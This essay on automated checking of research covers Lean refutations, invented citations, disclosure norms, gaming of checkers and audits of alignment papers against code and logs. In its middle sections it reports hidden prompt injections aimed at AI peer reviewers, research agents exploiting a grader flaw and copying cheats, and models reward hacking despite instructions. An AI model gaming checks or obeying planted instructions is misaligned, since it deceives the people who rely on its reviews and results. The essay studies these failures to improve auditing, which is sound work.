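Someone has to check each automated finding, and few people are qualified to. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, make a related complaint about the 722 AI-written mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI released in October. They argue that a result becomes accepted knowledge only after mathematicians have read, criticised and absorbed it, and that so many manuscripts use up the attention this requires. Their argument is weaker for theorems that Lean has checked, which are true whether or not anyone has absorbed them, than for the refutations in Formal Papers.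 Lean can't check whether Gemini understood what an author meant, so someone who knows the paper still has to review each flag.

### How a correct refutation can miss its target

Lean checks a proof against a statement written in code. It has no access to the sentence in the paper from which someone, or some model, derived that code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who are learning the language, illustrates the gap with Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem concerns positive whole numbers, and a careless translation might be:

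for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

In Lean the natural numbers include zero. Setting a, b and c to 0 and n to 3 gives 0 + 0 = 0, so the statement is false, and Lean would accept a proof of that. The proof would be valid but would have no bearing on Fermat's Last Theorem, which is about positive integers.

Other conventions in Lean cause similar trouble. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) give examples in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, including subtraction of natural numbers, where 2 − 3 equals 0, and division by zero, which gives 0 instead of an error. They ran automatic checks on five collections of problems that researchers use to test theorem-proving AI, including revised versions of each, about 10,000 problems in all. The checks raised 4,833 flags. For 398 of them, the software could prove that something was wrong, for example by finding a counterexample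 to a supposed theorem.

One of their examples shows how hard it can be to assign the blame. A problem asks for the whole-number solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy. With u defined as y − 2x, the printed answer is:

x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ

The printed answer is wrong because it swaps x and u. For x = 0 and y = 1, u is 1 and the left side is √3, which is not a power of 2 + √3. The correct left side, u + x√3, gives 1, which is the power with n = 0. The Lean version also omits the definition of u, so u can be any whole number, and the statement would be false even if the printed answer were right. Someone who refuted the Lean version and concluded that the source was wrong would therefore be correct, but the refutation would not prove it.

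Translation errors are also likely to be concentrated among the refutations. Gemini will probably prove a statement that a mistake has made easier, but if the mistake makes the statement false, the proof attempt fails, which prompts a search for a counterexample. If mistranslation turned a true key result into a false statement in just 2 percent of the papers, it would account for about 560 of the 1,109 refutations, or roughly half.

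An AI review of the translation may not catch these cases. *AI4SLT* (2026), which describes a project to write part of statistical learning theory in Lean, reports three wrongly translated statements that survived several rounds of the AI's own review. The agent kept failing to prove them and proposed larger and larger rewrites of the code, until a human constructed counterexamples showing that the statements themselves were wrong. The paper recommends rechecking the translation when proofs repeatedly fail.

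A successful proof is some evidence that the statement was translated correctly, which a refutation cannot provide. Xena discusses an AI-written Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The blogger knows of nobody who has carefully checked the definitions of the most unusual groups, and considers the proof itself by far the best evidence that the statement is right. That makes sense, because a mistake in the definitions would probably have made the theorem false and so impossible to prove. When Lean confirms a refutation, such a mistake may be the reason.

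A bad translation of a proof into Lean is easier to spot if the software restates it in plain language. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that does this for each step of a student's proof, so that students can see whether the translation matches what they meant before they trust the feedback.

Translating a proof into Lean can also hide real errors. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave ChatGPT a bad proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but the correct factorisation is (x + 1)(x − 1)². When they asked for a Lean version of that argument, ChatGPT returned a correct proof with the right factors. Lean accepted it, so the check did not reveal the original mistake. An unflagged paper in DeepMind's collection may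 therefore contain a faulty proof even though its translated theorems hold.

Researchers whose paper is flagged can often skip the Lean code and try the counterexample on the original wording. For Fermat's Last Theorem, a counterexample that uses zero can be ruled out in seconds, because the theorem covers only positive integers. If the counterexample meets every condition in the paper, including those the field takes for granted, and the conclusion still fails, the paper has an error even if the Lean translation was flawed.

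### Invented citations at NeurIPS

GPTZero, which sells a detector of AI-written text, had a member of staff verify by hand every citation its software flagged before it published the findings. Goldman (2026) reports in *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers* that the company scanned more than 4,000 papers from NeurIPS 2025 and found over 100 invented citations in at least 53 of them. The software searches the web and academic databases for each reference and flags any that it can't find or that only partly match a real paper.

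GPTZero describes its tool as more than 99 percent accurate, but the manual check was still necessary. If 4,000 papers had 40 references each, they would contain 160,000 references. A tool that wrongly flagged 1 percent of the genuine ones would produce about 1,600 false flags, many more than the invented citations the company reported.

Checking whether a cited paper exists is also much easier than judging a claimed refutation of a theorem. Anyone can repeat the search, and the author can disprove the finding by producing the paper. Establishing how the mistake arose is harder. Some entries listed authors called "John Smith" and "Jane Doe", and a co-founder of GPTZero mentioned real papers with five nonexistent authors added, which he thought no human would reasonably do. But the company also counted references with a missing co-author or an initial expanded into the wrong first name, and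 people made mistakes like that long before language models. Staff can confirm that such a reference is wrong without being able to tell whether an AI invented it.

The NeurIPS board put the share of affected papers at 1.1 percent and said that incorrect references do not necessarily invalidate a paper's content, since an author might only have asked a model to format a citation. That is fair, but a reader who finds one invented reference has good reason to check the others.

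GPTZero also had something to gain from the publicity. A few weeks earlier it had found 50 such citations in submissions to ICLR, another leading AI conference, and its chief executive said that ICLR had since hired the company to check future submissions. This doesn't make the flags wrong, but GPTZero's own employees judged whether they were correct.

### Telling the maintainer first

People who find flaws in software usually report them privately first to whoever maintains the program and agree on a period for fixing them, often 90 days. They publish the details once a fix is available or the time runs out. They wait mainly because attackers could exploit a flaw that became public before it was fixed.

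| | Who hears first | Who decides whether the flag is right | What happens to a wrong flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| statcheck reports on PubPeer | Authors and the public at the same time | Authors and readers, after posting | Hartgerink posts a new report |
| Formal Papers | The public | AI agents before release, then anyone willing to check | DeepMind can revise the entry |
| GPTZero's citation list | GPTZero's staff, then the press | GPTZero's staff, before release | GPTZero has to amend its own findings |
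| Software flaws | The maintainer | The maintainer, usually before release | The finder drops it, or a public catalogue marks it as rejected |

Security researchers report vulnerabilities privately mainly to keep attackers from exploiting them, which isn't a concern with a wrong p-value. But private reporting also lets the maintainer, who knows the code, dismiss a mistaken report before anyone else hears of it. In the same way, Schmidt could have explained his corrected p-values, and an author in DeepMind's collection could point to an unstated condition, before a false flag was published and had to be withdrawn.

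The deadline addresses the objection that statcheck's developers raised in 2016, after finding that authors who hear about an error in private may do nothing. It gives maintainers a reason to respond, because they know the finder will publish even if they don't. Hartgerink could easily have adopted the same rule, because PubPeer was already sending the emails.

Private reporting does not reduce the number of flags, and someone still has to read them all. A maintainer who receives hundreds of machine-generated reports is in much the same position as the psychologists of 2016, except that the reports are not public. The finder can help by checking the reports before sending them, as GPTZero's staff did, or by sending the most serious ones first.

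Both reasons for private notice can apply to alignment research. A flaw in a method for monitoring AI systems may show people how to evade the monitoring, so the developer needs time to repair it. But the developer may also be relying on the flawed result to justify releasing a model. Waiting ninety days would then leave the public exposed to a risk that the auditor already knows about, and the developer, though best placed to judge the flag, would have an interest in rejecting it. The auditor would then need a much shorter deadline, and someone other than the developer to decide whether the flag is right.

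## How authors and research agents adapt to a checker

Once a flag has consequences, authors have a reason to avoid one, and correcting the paper isn't always the easiest way. Hullman (2026), in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, uses a standard idea from economics to explain the problem. If someone who wants good research can observe and reward only certain signs of it, researchers will put more effort into those signs and less into work that nobody measures, such as developing a stronger theory.

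In an invented example, a checker examines 1,000 papers, 100 of which have a serious fault. It flags 80 of the faulty papers and none of the sound ones. Of the 920 papers that pass, 20 are faulty, or about 2 percent. Then a journal starts to require a pass. Authors fix the fault in 40 of the flagged papers and find a way to get the other 40 past the checker without fixing them. Now all 1,000 papers pass and 60 of them are faulty, or 6 percent. The check has reduced the number of faulty papers from 100 to 60. But it flags none of those 60, so its sensitivity on the new submissions is zero, and anyone who still relies on the old 2 percent figure will underestimate the risk nearly threefold.

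### Three ways to pass

Suppose a psychologist writes t(28) = 1.95, p < .05, and statcheck flags it because the recomputed p-value is .061. The psychologist could print the correct p-value and stop calling the result significant. Moving the result into a table, where statcheck usually can't read it, would also remove the flag, as would fraudulently changing the t value until the three numbers match.

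AI feedback can prompt authors to revise their papers. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised experiment on 31,020 preprints in which AI feedback raised the share revised within a month by about 13 percent relative to the control group. That figure doesn't measure how many revisions fixed a real fault. But no publication decision depended on the feedback, so authors had little to gain from a revision that only looked like an improvement.

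Authors can keep a result from being checked without meaning to. For example, an author may add an effect size to a result, causing statcheck to skip it. If flags become rarer after a journal adopts statcheck, authors may have become more careful, or the program may be reading fewer of their results. To tell which, the journal must also track the share of results that statcheck reads.

A pass also gives no information about results the author left out. A researcher who runs ten independent tests of effects that don't exist has a 40 percent chance of at least one significant result (1 − 0.95^10). If the paper correctly reports only that result, statcheck will pass it. Selective reporting is much older than statcheck, so it isn't a response to the program. But a journal that treats a pass as a mark of quality rewards this researcher as much as one who ran a single test.

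### From plagiarism software to tortured phrases

The best-documented case of adaptation is authors using paraphrasing software to get copied text past plagiarism detectors. *Tortured phrases* (Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov, 2021) named the odd wordings this produces and reported examples such as "counterfeit consciousness" for "artificial intelligence".

The paraphrasing hid the copying from plagiarism detectors but left tortured phrases that other software could search for. *Decontamination of the scientific literature* (2022) describes how Cabanac's team adds any new phrases it finds to the list its screener uses. By October 2021, the team had flagged 1,823 papers this way. By early 2025, according to *Unveiling tortured phrases in Humanities and Social Sciences* (2025), it had flagged more than 18,000 articles with at least five different tortured phrases each, and publishers had retracted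 about 2,900 of them.

A person still has to read what the software finds. *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"* (2025) quotes many tortured phrases to discuss them, such as "arbitrary timberland" for "random forest", a machine-learning method. Its author expected the screener to flag the article and a human checker to clear it.

This signal exists only because the paraphrasing tools were crude. Language models can reword a text without such mistakes. Wang and colleagues describe a demonstration in which researchers generated three manuscripts, each in about two hours, whose wording differed enough to stay below the warning thresholds of similarity checks.

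Authors can also drop a telltale word once they know about it. In early 2024 researchers pointed out that ChatGPT overused certain words, including "delve". Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, found that "delve" soon became much rarer in preprint abstracts, while "significant", another overused word, kept spreading. They suggest that some authors now edit the model's output or choose among several versions. Newer models may also have used "delve" less, so editing may not explain the whole drop. Such evidence is unusual. Wang and colleagues found that studies rarely follow a venue from when it introduces a defence to when authors respond.

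### Text aimed at AI reviewers

In July 2025 *Nikkei Asia* reported that some researchers had hidden instructions in their manuscripts asking AI reviewers for a favourable review. The instructions were in white or microscopic text that human readers would not notice. In *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, Lin (2025) found 18 such papers on the preprint site arXiv and none on four others. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers*, *Nature* also counted 18, all related to computer science, whose authors listed 44 institutions in 11 countries.

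These counts are a minimum. Authors could include the text in a confidential submission and delete it before posting the paper publicly, so nobody knows how common the practice is.

Some authors admitted that the practice was inappropriate, while others defended it as a trap for reviewers who broke the rules by using AI. Lin rejects that defence because a trap could use any harmless instruction, and all of these instructions were requests for praise. Many were nearly identical, which suggests authors had copied them from one another.

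In a study that Lin cites, hidden instructions raised average scores from 5.34 to 7.99, but in Lin's own test they made no difference when he explicitly asked the model for criticism. An auditor who asks for a list of faults may therefore be harder to mislead this way than a reviewer who asks for a verdict, though one informal test can't establish that.

ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, ruled in 2025 that hiding text in a paper to obtain a favourable AI review is scientific misconduct, even though it barred reviewers from writing reviews with AI. The organisers compared hiding such text to offering a bribe to a reviewer who isn't supposed to take one (quoted in Willison, 2025).

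### Higher scores without better science

Hidden text is easy to prohibit because it has no place in an honest paper. It's harder to decide which ordinary rewriting to prohibit. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, found that rewriting alone raised AI reviewers' scores by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale. Wang and colleagues cite another experiment in which rewriting raised scores by an average of 1.21 points without changing the evidence. Some criticisms of unchanged weaknesses became milder or disappeared.

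One objection is that clearer writing does improve a paper. Baumann and colleagues reply that no human supervised the rewriting and that its more substantive changes were mostly interpretations the results did not support, which made the papers worse.

AI reviewers can also overlook damage to a paper's argument. Wang and colleagues describe another study in which researchers made 391 changes that broke the link between a paper's evidence and its claims, and 540 that left the paper sound. The AI reviewers' scores did not differ significantly between the two groups. This is a strong reason not to reward authors for a high score. A list of specific faults is a better basis for an audit because someone can check each fault, and because the best models now catch most planted errors.

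AI reviewers may also favour papers that AI has written. Baumann and colleagues had OpenAI models rewrite the papers, and OpenAI reviewers tended to raise the papers' scores more than Claude reviewers did. The researchers consider this consistent with self-preference, a known tendency of language models to rate their own output highly. But no Claude model rewrote any papers, so OpenAI's reviewers may respond more to rewriting of any kind. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to have both companies' models rewrite papers and then review all the results.

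### Whether an AI reviewer can be impossible to game

Baumann and colleagues argue that AI should not review papers until it can resist gaming. Hullman agrees that gaming is a serious problem but thinks no AI reviewer will ever fully resist it. Nobody can observe scientific quality directly, so a reviewer has to rely on detectable signs, such as whether a result survives a different analysis. To resist gaming completely, an AI reviewer would need a fixed set of signs that reliably separates good science from bad in every context.

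Hullman argues that no such set exists. Copernicus's model of the solar system was simpler than the Earth-centred one but at first less accurate, so a reviewer that rewarded accuracy would have rejected it. Replication can also mislead. A false result can replicate reliably if a benchmark's questions have leaked into a model's training data, and a real improvement can fail to replicate because the benchmark is too small.

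How useful a sign is also depends on what the reviewer wants to know. Hullman shows this with a statistical model based on 100 psychology replication studies. Knowing whether a result was significant and whether it replicated helped a reviewer decide whether the original study had measured a strong enough signal, but not whether the effect was in the right direction.

Hullman would allow AI in reviewing, but thinks a tool's developers should state which sign it detects, what that sign is supposed to indicate, which decision the sign should affect and how authors are likely to adapt. Hullman also accepts basic integrity checks, such as searching for fake citations or rerunning a paper's code, as long as nobody treats a pass as proof of quality.

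The argument is convincing for overall judgements of quality but weaker for narrow checks. A theorem that Lean has verified is true as stated, however hard its author tried to fool the software. Some checks are also harder to game than others, and a check can be useful if gaming it takes more work than fixing the fault. Wang and colleagues report that some AI reviewers resist hidden instructions far better than others, and that one became more robust after its developers trained it against increasingly strong attacks.

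Baumann and colleagues also give a good reason to require AI reviewers to be harder to manipulate than human ones. A trick that works on a popular model will work wherever reviewers use that model, while human reviewers may not all fall for the same trick.

### Research agents learn faster than researchers

A researcher might submit a few papers a year and learn from a handful of reviews, but an AI research agent can send an auditor one version after another. Its developer can then train the agent on the verdicts or keep only the versions that pass. Even if no one intends to deceive, such training may favour errors that the auditor can't detect.

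If an auditor catches a certain fault 80 percent of the time, a paper with that fault has a 20 percent chance of passing on the first attempt. With ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one passes is 89 percent (1 − 0.8^10). Attempts to hide the same fault are not independent, which lowers that chance, but an agent that learns from each rejection could raise it. Ten reviews by the Skepthical system, at $2.41 each, would cost about $24.

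A method for passing a checker can also spread from one agent to others. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind study in which 100 agents worked together on 71 open math problems. One agent discovered a flaw in the automatic grader, and others learned how to exploit it from a shared library of accepted solutions. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the agents had "solved" all 34 remaining problems about an hour and a half after the start. Lean checked the proofs in this study, so even formal verification depends on the reliability of the software around it.

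*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with about 20,000 agents, on how such cheating spreads. The agents received programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The rules forbade writing code just to satisfy a test and required agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. In most experiments, agents could read a record of their teammates' submissions, and software usually labelled a submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests.

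When the record contained an accepted cheat, 94 percent of agents cheated, compared with 4 percent when it contained only honest work. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but other agents could still learn from the record how to pass the test. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat there, 59 cheated too.

Like a checker that flags every correct paper, the faulty test left cheating as the only way to pass. After seeing honest teammates fail, 14 percent of agents cheated, compared with none when the record was empty. Admitting that the test was faulty reduced copying from 86 to 44 percent in GPT-4.1, but only from 95 to 81 percent in GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments. An auditor that often flags sound work could therefore push agents towards gaming it.

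These experiments covered only programming, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. The results also depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 trials and reported the faulty test every time. But a developer can't assume that an instruction will produce such behaviour. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes a test in which a model cheated 80 percent of the time, whether or not the prompt included "Please do not cheat."

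### Hidden checks

Vaid recommends that systems label work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, since agents can't tailor their code to a test they haven't seen. Conferences have tried hidden checks on their reviewers. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) explains that the organisers hid instructions in submitted papers to catch reviewers who used a language model after agreeing not to. The instructions would subtly change any review a model wrote. Baumann and colleagues report that ICML flagged about 1 percent of reviews and rejected 497 papers as a result, about 2 percent of all submissions.

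The method is less effective once people notice it. NeurIPS used hidden instructions later that year, and The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that one reviewer, the computer scientist Sören Auer, saw the text after converting a paper into a Word document. He assumed the authors had put it there and initially rejected the paper, but changed his mind after finding similar text in a second one. Auer said such traps damage trust, whereas Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML, said researchers there had shown "overwhelming support".

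Secrecy is harder to justify when the auditor judges research. Baumann and colleagues want conferences to publish their AI reviewers' prompts and model versions so that outsiders can look for biases, but that would also help people game the reviews. A compromise would be to publish what the auditor looks for but keep the specific tests secret and change them regularly. Wang and colleagues warn that secrecy offers limited protection, because changes that sway one model often sway others. Limiting the number of attempts would also help. In the example above, an agent with two attempts instead of ten would have a 36 percent chance of passing.

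### Random deep audits

In a random deep audit, experts would rerun experiments or check data by hand for a small random sample of papers, including papers with no flags, so authors could not know in advance whether theirs would be checked. The nearest real case, at the computational linguistics conference ACL (2026), was neither random nor deep. The conference used software to look for nonexistent references in papers it had already accepted, and it rejected more than 100 papers after human experts confirmed the flags. Acceptance therefore did not protect authors whose papers had invented references.

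For the threat of an audit to deter gaming, the expected loss has to exceed the gain:

chance of an audit × chance that it finds the fault × loss if caught > gain from gaming

If auditors examine 5 percent of papers and find 80 percent of the faults in them, an author who games the check has a 4 percent chance of getting caught. To deter the author, the penalty has to be more than 25 times the gain. A retraction may well do that much harm to a researcher's career. An AI agent has no career to lose, so its developer would have to build the penalty into training or selection and make it far larger than the reward for passing.

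Random audits would be useful even if they deterred nobody, because they would show how many faulty papers pass the routine check. If auditors examine 100 unflagged papers and find six that are faulty, the true rate is probably between 2 and 13 percent. Repeating the audit each year could reveal that authors have adapted. But to reliably detect a rise from 2 to 6 percent, as in the example at the start of this section, auditors would need to examine almost 400 papers each year, which is a lot for a field as small as alignment research.

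Auditors also need something to examine. Of the 24 systems that Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) looked at in *Autonomous Research Agents*, 83 percent had released their code, but only 38 percent had released the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run.

### Rewards for corrections

If a checker's flag can only hurt an author, hiding a fault may be safer than admitting it. A journal or developer could change that by giving authors credit for corrections, including corrections to their own work. The case for giving credit rests mostly on reasoning about incentives, but the studies of AI agents suggest what such a scheme would need.

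Some agents in DeepMind's study objected to the cheating and had a channel for reporting problems, but Clark notes that nobody was actively monitoring it. In Vaid's experiments, after a warning from an honest teammate, 20 percent of agents cheated if the record did not label the cheat, but 82 percent did if the record had already marked the cheat as accepted. An error report is therefore most useful if it reaches someone who can act on it before others start to build on the result.

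Authors could game this reward too, for example by planting small mistakes to correct later. Tying credit to how much a correction changes a paper's conclusions would make that less worthwhile, because an author would have to publish a seriously wrong result to earn much.

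## Checking an alignment paper against its code, data and logs

Statcheck can test a p-value because psychologists print the numbers needed to recompute it. Alignment papers rarely report results with that kind of redundancy. If a paper reports that a training method cut a model's deceptive answers from 30 to 12 percent, readers can check very little from the two percentages alone. If they know the test had 500 questions, they could use the logic of the GRIM test to rule out a figure such as 12.3 percent, but that catches only a few slips. The numbers behind the percentages are in the paper's code, data and logs, so the counterpart of statcheck would check that each reported number follows from the run that is supposed to have produced it.

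### Tracing one number to its run

Suppose a paper defines its measure as the share of the model's answers that are deceptive. A human or AI auditor would check the paper in five steps.

1. Extract the claim, including the model, the questions, the definition of a deceptive answer and the reported figure.
2. Find the script that computed the figure and the log of the run.
3. Recompute the figure. The log labels 60 of 500 items as deceptive, which gives 12 percent, as reported.
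4. Compare what the script did with what the paper describes. The script divides by all 500 questions, but the trained model refused to answer 200 of them. It gave 300 answers, and 60 of those, or 20 percent, were deceptive. The untrained model answered every question, so its 30 percent stands.
5. Report the gap, pointing to the line of the script and the count in the log.

By the paper's definition, deception fell from 30 to 20 percent. Either correcting the figure or changing the definition might be reasonable. None of these steps tests whether the labels really identify deception.

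The logs might also show that the researchers trained the model five times, got 12, 17, 19, 20 and 22 percent, and reported only the best result, 12 percent, rather than the average of 18 percent. An auditor who tests the published model with the published script will get 12 percent again, so the selection is visible only in the complete logs. If the researchers deleted the logs of the other four runs, the auditor could not detect it.

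### Reproducible results with errors in them

An audit that stops after the third step can confirm a wrong result. The best evidence comes from social science. In *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, Brodeur and colleagues (2026) report on teams of researchers who reran the analyses in 110 articles from leading journals that require authors to share data and code. About 85 percent of the articles were reproducible, but the teams found coding errors in about a quarter. Singh, Reyes Retana Torre and Jones (2026), in a World Bank blog post, *AI is writing more research code*, put the number of articles with errors at 26. Only about 17 articles failed to reproduce, so at least nine must have reproduced despite an error.

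Some of the errors were serious. Authors had duplicated observations on a large scale, mislabelled who received the treatment under study, or used a different model from the one they described. Not every error affected an article's conclusions. The teams probably missed other errors, because many authors had shared their cleaned data but not the raw data or the code that cleaned it.

Teams spent an average of 13 working days on each article. They showed their findings to the authors before publishing them, which Hartgerink had not done with his statcheck reports. About 95 percent of the authors responded, and around two thirds of the teams said the exchange had improved their report.

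Singh and colleagues have written instructions for an AI coding agent to do part of this work, with more than 60 checks. The agent reads the code and documentation but doesn't run anything or open the data. It can notice, for example, that a comment describes one method of calculating standard errors while the code uses another. It flagged all three such errors in a small test package, but the team had chosen them to illustrate the tool, so the result doesn't estimate the tool's sensitivity.

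Singh and colleagues also cite a test in which AI agents wrote code for economic analysis. Letting the agents run and revise their code raised the share of correct results from 79 to 97 percent. In every remaining failure, the code ran without raising an error but returned a wrong number.

### Reading the code and running it

*Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ReAgent, a system that reads and runs the code behind a paper. It turns each claim into a structured record of the method, dataset, settings and reported result, then finds the matching code and looks for discrepancies. After that, it runs the experiments. It is allowed to fix small problems, such as a wrong file path, but not to change the method.

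ReAgent distinguishes results that don't match the paper from results it couldn't test. In one project, the paper reported an image-quality score of 32.24 and ReAgent got 30.66. The file that should have contained the trained model was a web page, so ReAgent could run only the last part of the experiment. It recorded the claim as blocked rather than as a mismatch, which would have been a false flag.

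The researchers tested ReAgent on machine-learning projects carried out by AI agents. They started with 188 projects and excluded 92, mostly because a dataset or trained model was unavailable. They checked the other 96 by hand for discrepancies between paper and code, with Claude models suggesting candidates, and found at least one in 28 projects. The most common discrepancies were code that differed substantially from the described method (10 projects) and test data or answers that leaked into model development (7).

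The reported numbers were reproducible in 33 projects, but in eight of those (24 percent) the code did not match the paper. Code and paper also disagreed in 20 of the other 63 projects (32 percent), and the difference between the two rates could easily be due to chance. In this sample, reproducing a paper's numbers gave little indication of whether the paper described its method correctly.

ReAgent's own flags were unreliable. The counts below are for the stage that only reads the code, and are derived from the accuracy and sensitivity Shen and colleagues report. Static-Audit is their adaptation of an earlier tool, Codex is OpenAI's general coding agent, and all three systems used the model GPT-5.4.

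| System | Projects flagged | Right flags | False flags | Missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static-Audit | 94 | 28 | 66 | 0 | 30% |
| Codex | 66 | 19 | 47 | 9 | 29% |
| ReAgent | 39 | 23 | 16 | 5 | 59% |

Static-Audit missed no discrepancies because it flagged nearly every project. Its original developers designed it to find other problems, so the comparison is a little unfair. ReAgent did much better, but it still flagged 16 of the 68 projects without a discrepancy. If only 10 percent of alignment papers had a discrepancy, and ReAgent performed equally well on them, about 28 percent of its flags would be correct. Someone would have to check each flag, though this is fairly quick when the flag points to a particular line of code.

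### Fixed rules followed by a second model

The system most like statcheck is the first stage of *VeriLoop* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), which uses ordinary code with no language model and runs in milliseconds. It searches the logs for each decimal number in a report, allowing for rounding and conversion to percentages. It flags a number that appears in no log, has the wrong sign, or is missing from the log the report cites. Other rules search the code for suspicious patterns, such as scores typed in by hand.

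An audit of AI-written papers, cited by Yang and colleagues, gives some reason to expect such a simple check to be useful. AI reviewers had overlooked 86 percent of the fabricated claims, and 86 percent of the fabricated results contradicted logs that already existed.

VeriLoop's main test used 16 small research projects produced by AI agents, seven of them defective. The rules blocked five of the seven, one of them by luck. That project's report gave a total of 720.591 when the monthly figures added up to 720.587, but the rules flagged other numbers, which the report had converted to millions of dollars. They would have blocked the project even if the total had been right.

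The two defects that the rules missed show the limits of matching numbers. In one project, a script divided by the wrong sample size. The report copied the wrong result from the log, so there was no mismatch to find, as with the invented 12 percent. In the other project, the evidence didn't support the conclusion.

The rules also blocked two of the nine sound projects. In one, the agent had calculated a confidence interval from logged counts and said so in its report, but the interval itself was not in any log. The other report described a result as "1.4598 percentage points below" another, where the log had −1.4598. As with statcheck's false flags on corrected p-values, the numbers were right but the rules didn't account for how the author got them.

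VeriLoop's second stage is a language model that reads the code, logs and report. When that model was Codex, it caught all seven defective projects and blocked none of the sound ones. Adding the rules to Codex caught nothing more and raised two false alarms. Yang and colleagues suggest that the rules about numbers should usually pass their flags to the model as evidence instead of blocking a project outright, which seems right.

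Seven defects are too few to establish much, since even a perfect score is compatible with a true sensitivity of about 65 percent. The researchers also finalised the rules after seeing the 16 projects and reclassified one project from defective to sound after an audit. With the original label, Codex would have caught seven of eight.

The finished rules wrongly flagged 0.69 percent of the numbers in 18 new projects. At that rate, a paper with 100 numbers would have a 50 percent chance of at least one false flag, assuming false flags are independent. None of the new projects had a defect, so we don't know how often the rules catch defects in projects they weren't fitted to.

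### What a failed reproduction shows

When there are no logs, an auditor has to repeat the experiment. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents can do this. They chose one number from each of 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers, taking it from the experiment that needed the least computing but still supported the paper's main claim. They fixed the target number, the tolerance and the computing budget in advance, then gave each paper to four agents.

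The agents succeeded in 73 of 400 attempts. The best agent reproduced 14 of the 34 papers (41 percent) that had released code, data and a trained model. Among papers that had released no code, the best agent reproduced 15 percent. Three of the four agents used open-weight models, and stronger models would probably do better.

Much of the failure was the agents' own. On average they gave up after using 29 percent of the computing budget, and in 63 attempts they wrote the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. A failed attempt is therefore weak evidence against a paper. Suppose that 10 percent of papers report a wrong number, that an agent never reproduces a wrong number, and that it reproduces a right one 41 percent of the time. After a failure, the chance that the number is wrong rises only from 10 to 16 percent:

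0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.59) ≈ 0.16

Claude Sonnet 5, the AI auditor that graded the attempts, did much better than the agents. It treated an agent's final report as unverified and traced each number to the run that had produced it. If the logs were not enough to check a number, it recomputed the result from the saved outputs. An agent scored zero if it had copied the number from the paper or typed it into the code.

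Human graders scored 396 of the attempts without seeing the auditor's grades. The auditor's verdicts on which attempts had succeeded had an F1 score of 0.82 when measured against the human verdicts. F1 combines sensitivity and precision, and a perfect score is 1. The auditor's task was almost exactly the narrow check described above, which is easier than repeating an experiment from scratch. Researchers who want their work to be easy to audit should therefore publish their logs and saved outputs as well as their code.

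### Experts working with an audit agent

In the *DiscoveryAgent* test with planted errors, scientists who could question an audit agent found 14 times as many valid errors as those who reviewed the research by hand. The share of their findings that matched planted errors was also nine times that of scientists who had only the paper and code. A share cannot exceed 100 percent, so theirs was at most about 11 percent. The ninefold difference is therefore partly due to how badly people do when they review such work unaided.

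The study also can't separate the effect of the audit agent from the effect of having more evidence. DiscoveryAgent saves every step of a project, and the audit agent could search all of it, including logs that the comparison group did not have. Researchers would have to give both groups the logs to find out how much the agent itself contributes.

In a separate test without human reviewers, an audit agent identified planted errors in such records with an F1 score of 0.965. Audit agents also found a real fault, in which the research agent had gained access to test data while developing a model. Because the system had saved each step, the team could find the round where this happened, return to an earlier version, block the access and repeat the work.

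### Private models and logs

These four systems were tested on machine learning and other sciences, not on alignment research in particular, although RECLAIM's sample may include some alignment papers. The AI monitors in Chen and colleagues' alignment study did similar work, comparing each write-up with its code. The same methods should work about as well on alignment papers that use public models and release their artefacts as they do on other machine-learning papers. Saved outputs are especially useful in alignment research because a language model often labels answers as deceptive or not. If the model's developer later changes or withdraws it, a rerun may produce different labels, but an auditor can still recompute the original figure from the saved labels.

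Many of the most important claims concern models and logs that developers keep private, so outsiders can check them only if the developer gives them access. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic shared five passages removed from the public version and a draft of its internal review, and answered more than two dozen questions. METR therefore had much more information than readers of the public report, but the answers were still the developer's account of the evidence.

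METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic shows how extensive such access can be and how little of the resulting information may become public. It examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research, but an audit of alignment claims would face the same difficulty. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that a small team spent 11 weeks on the assessment, studied internal data on released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

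The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica notes that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. Outsiders would want to check the choice of analysis, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

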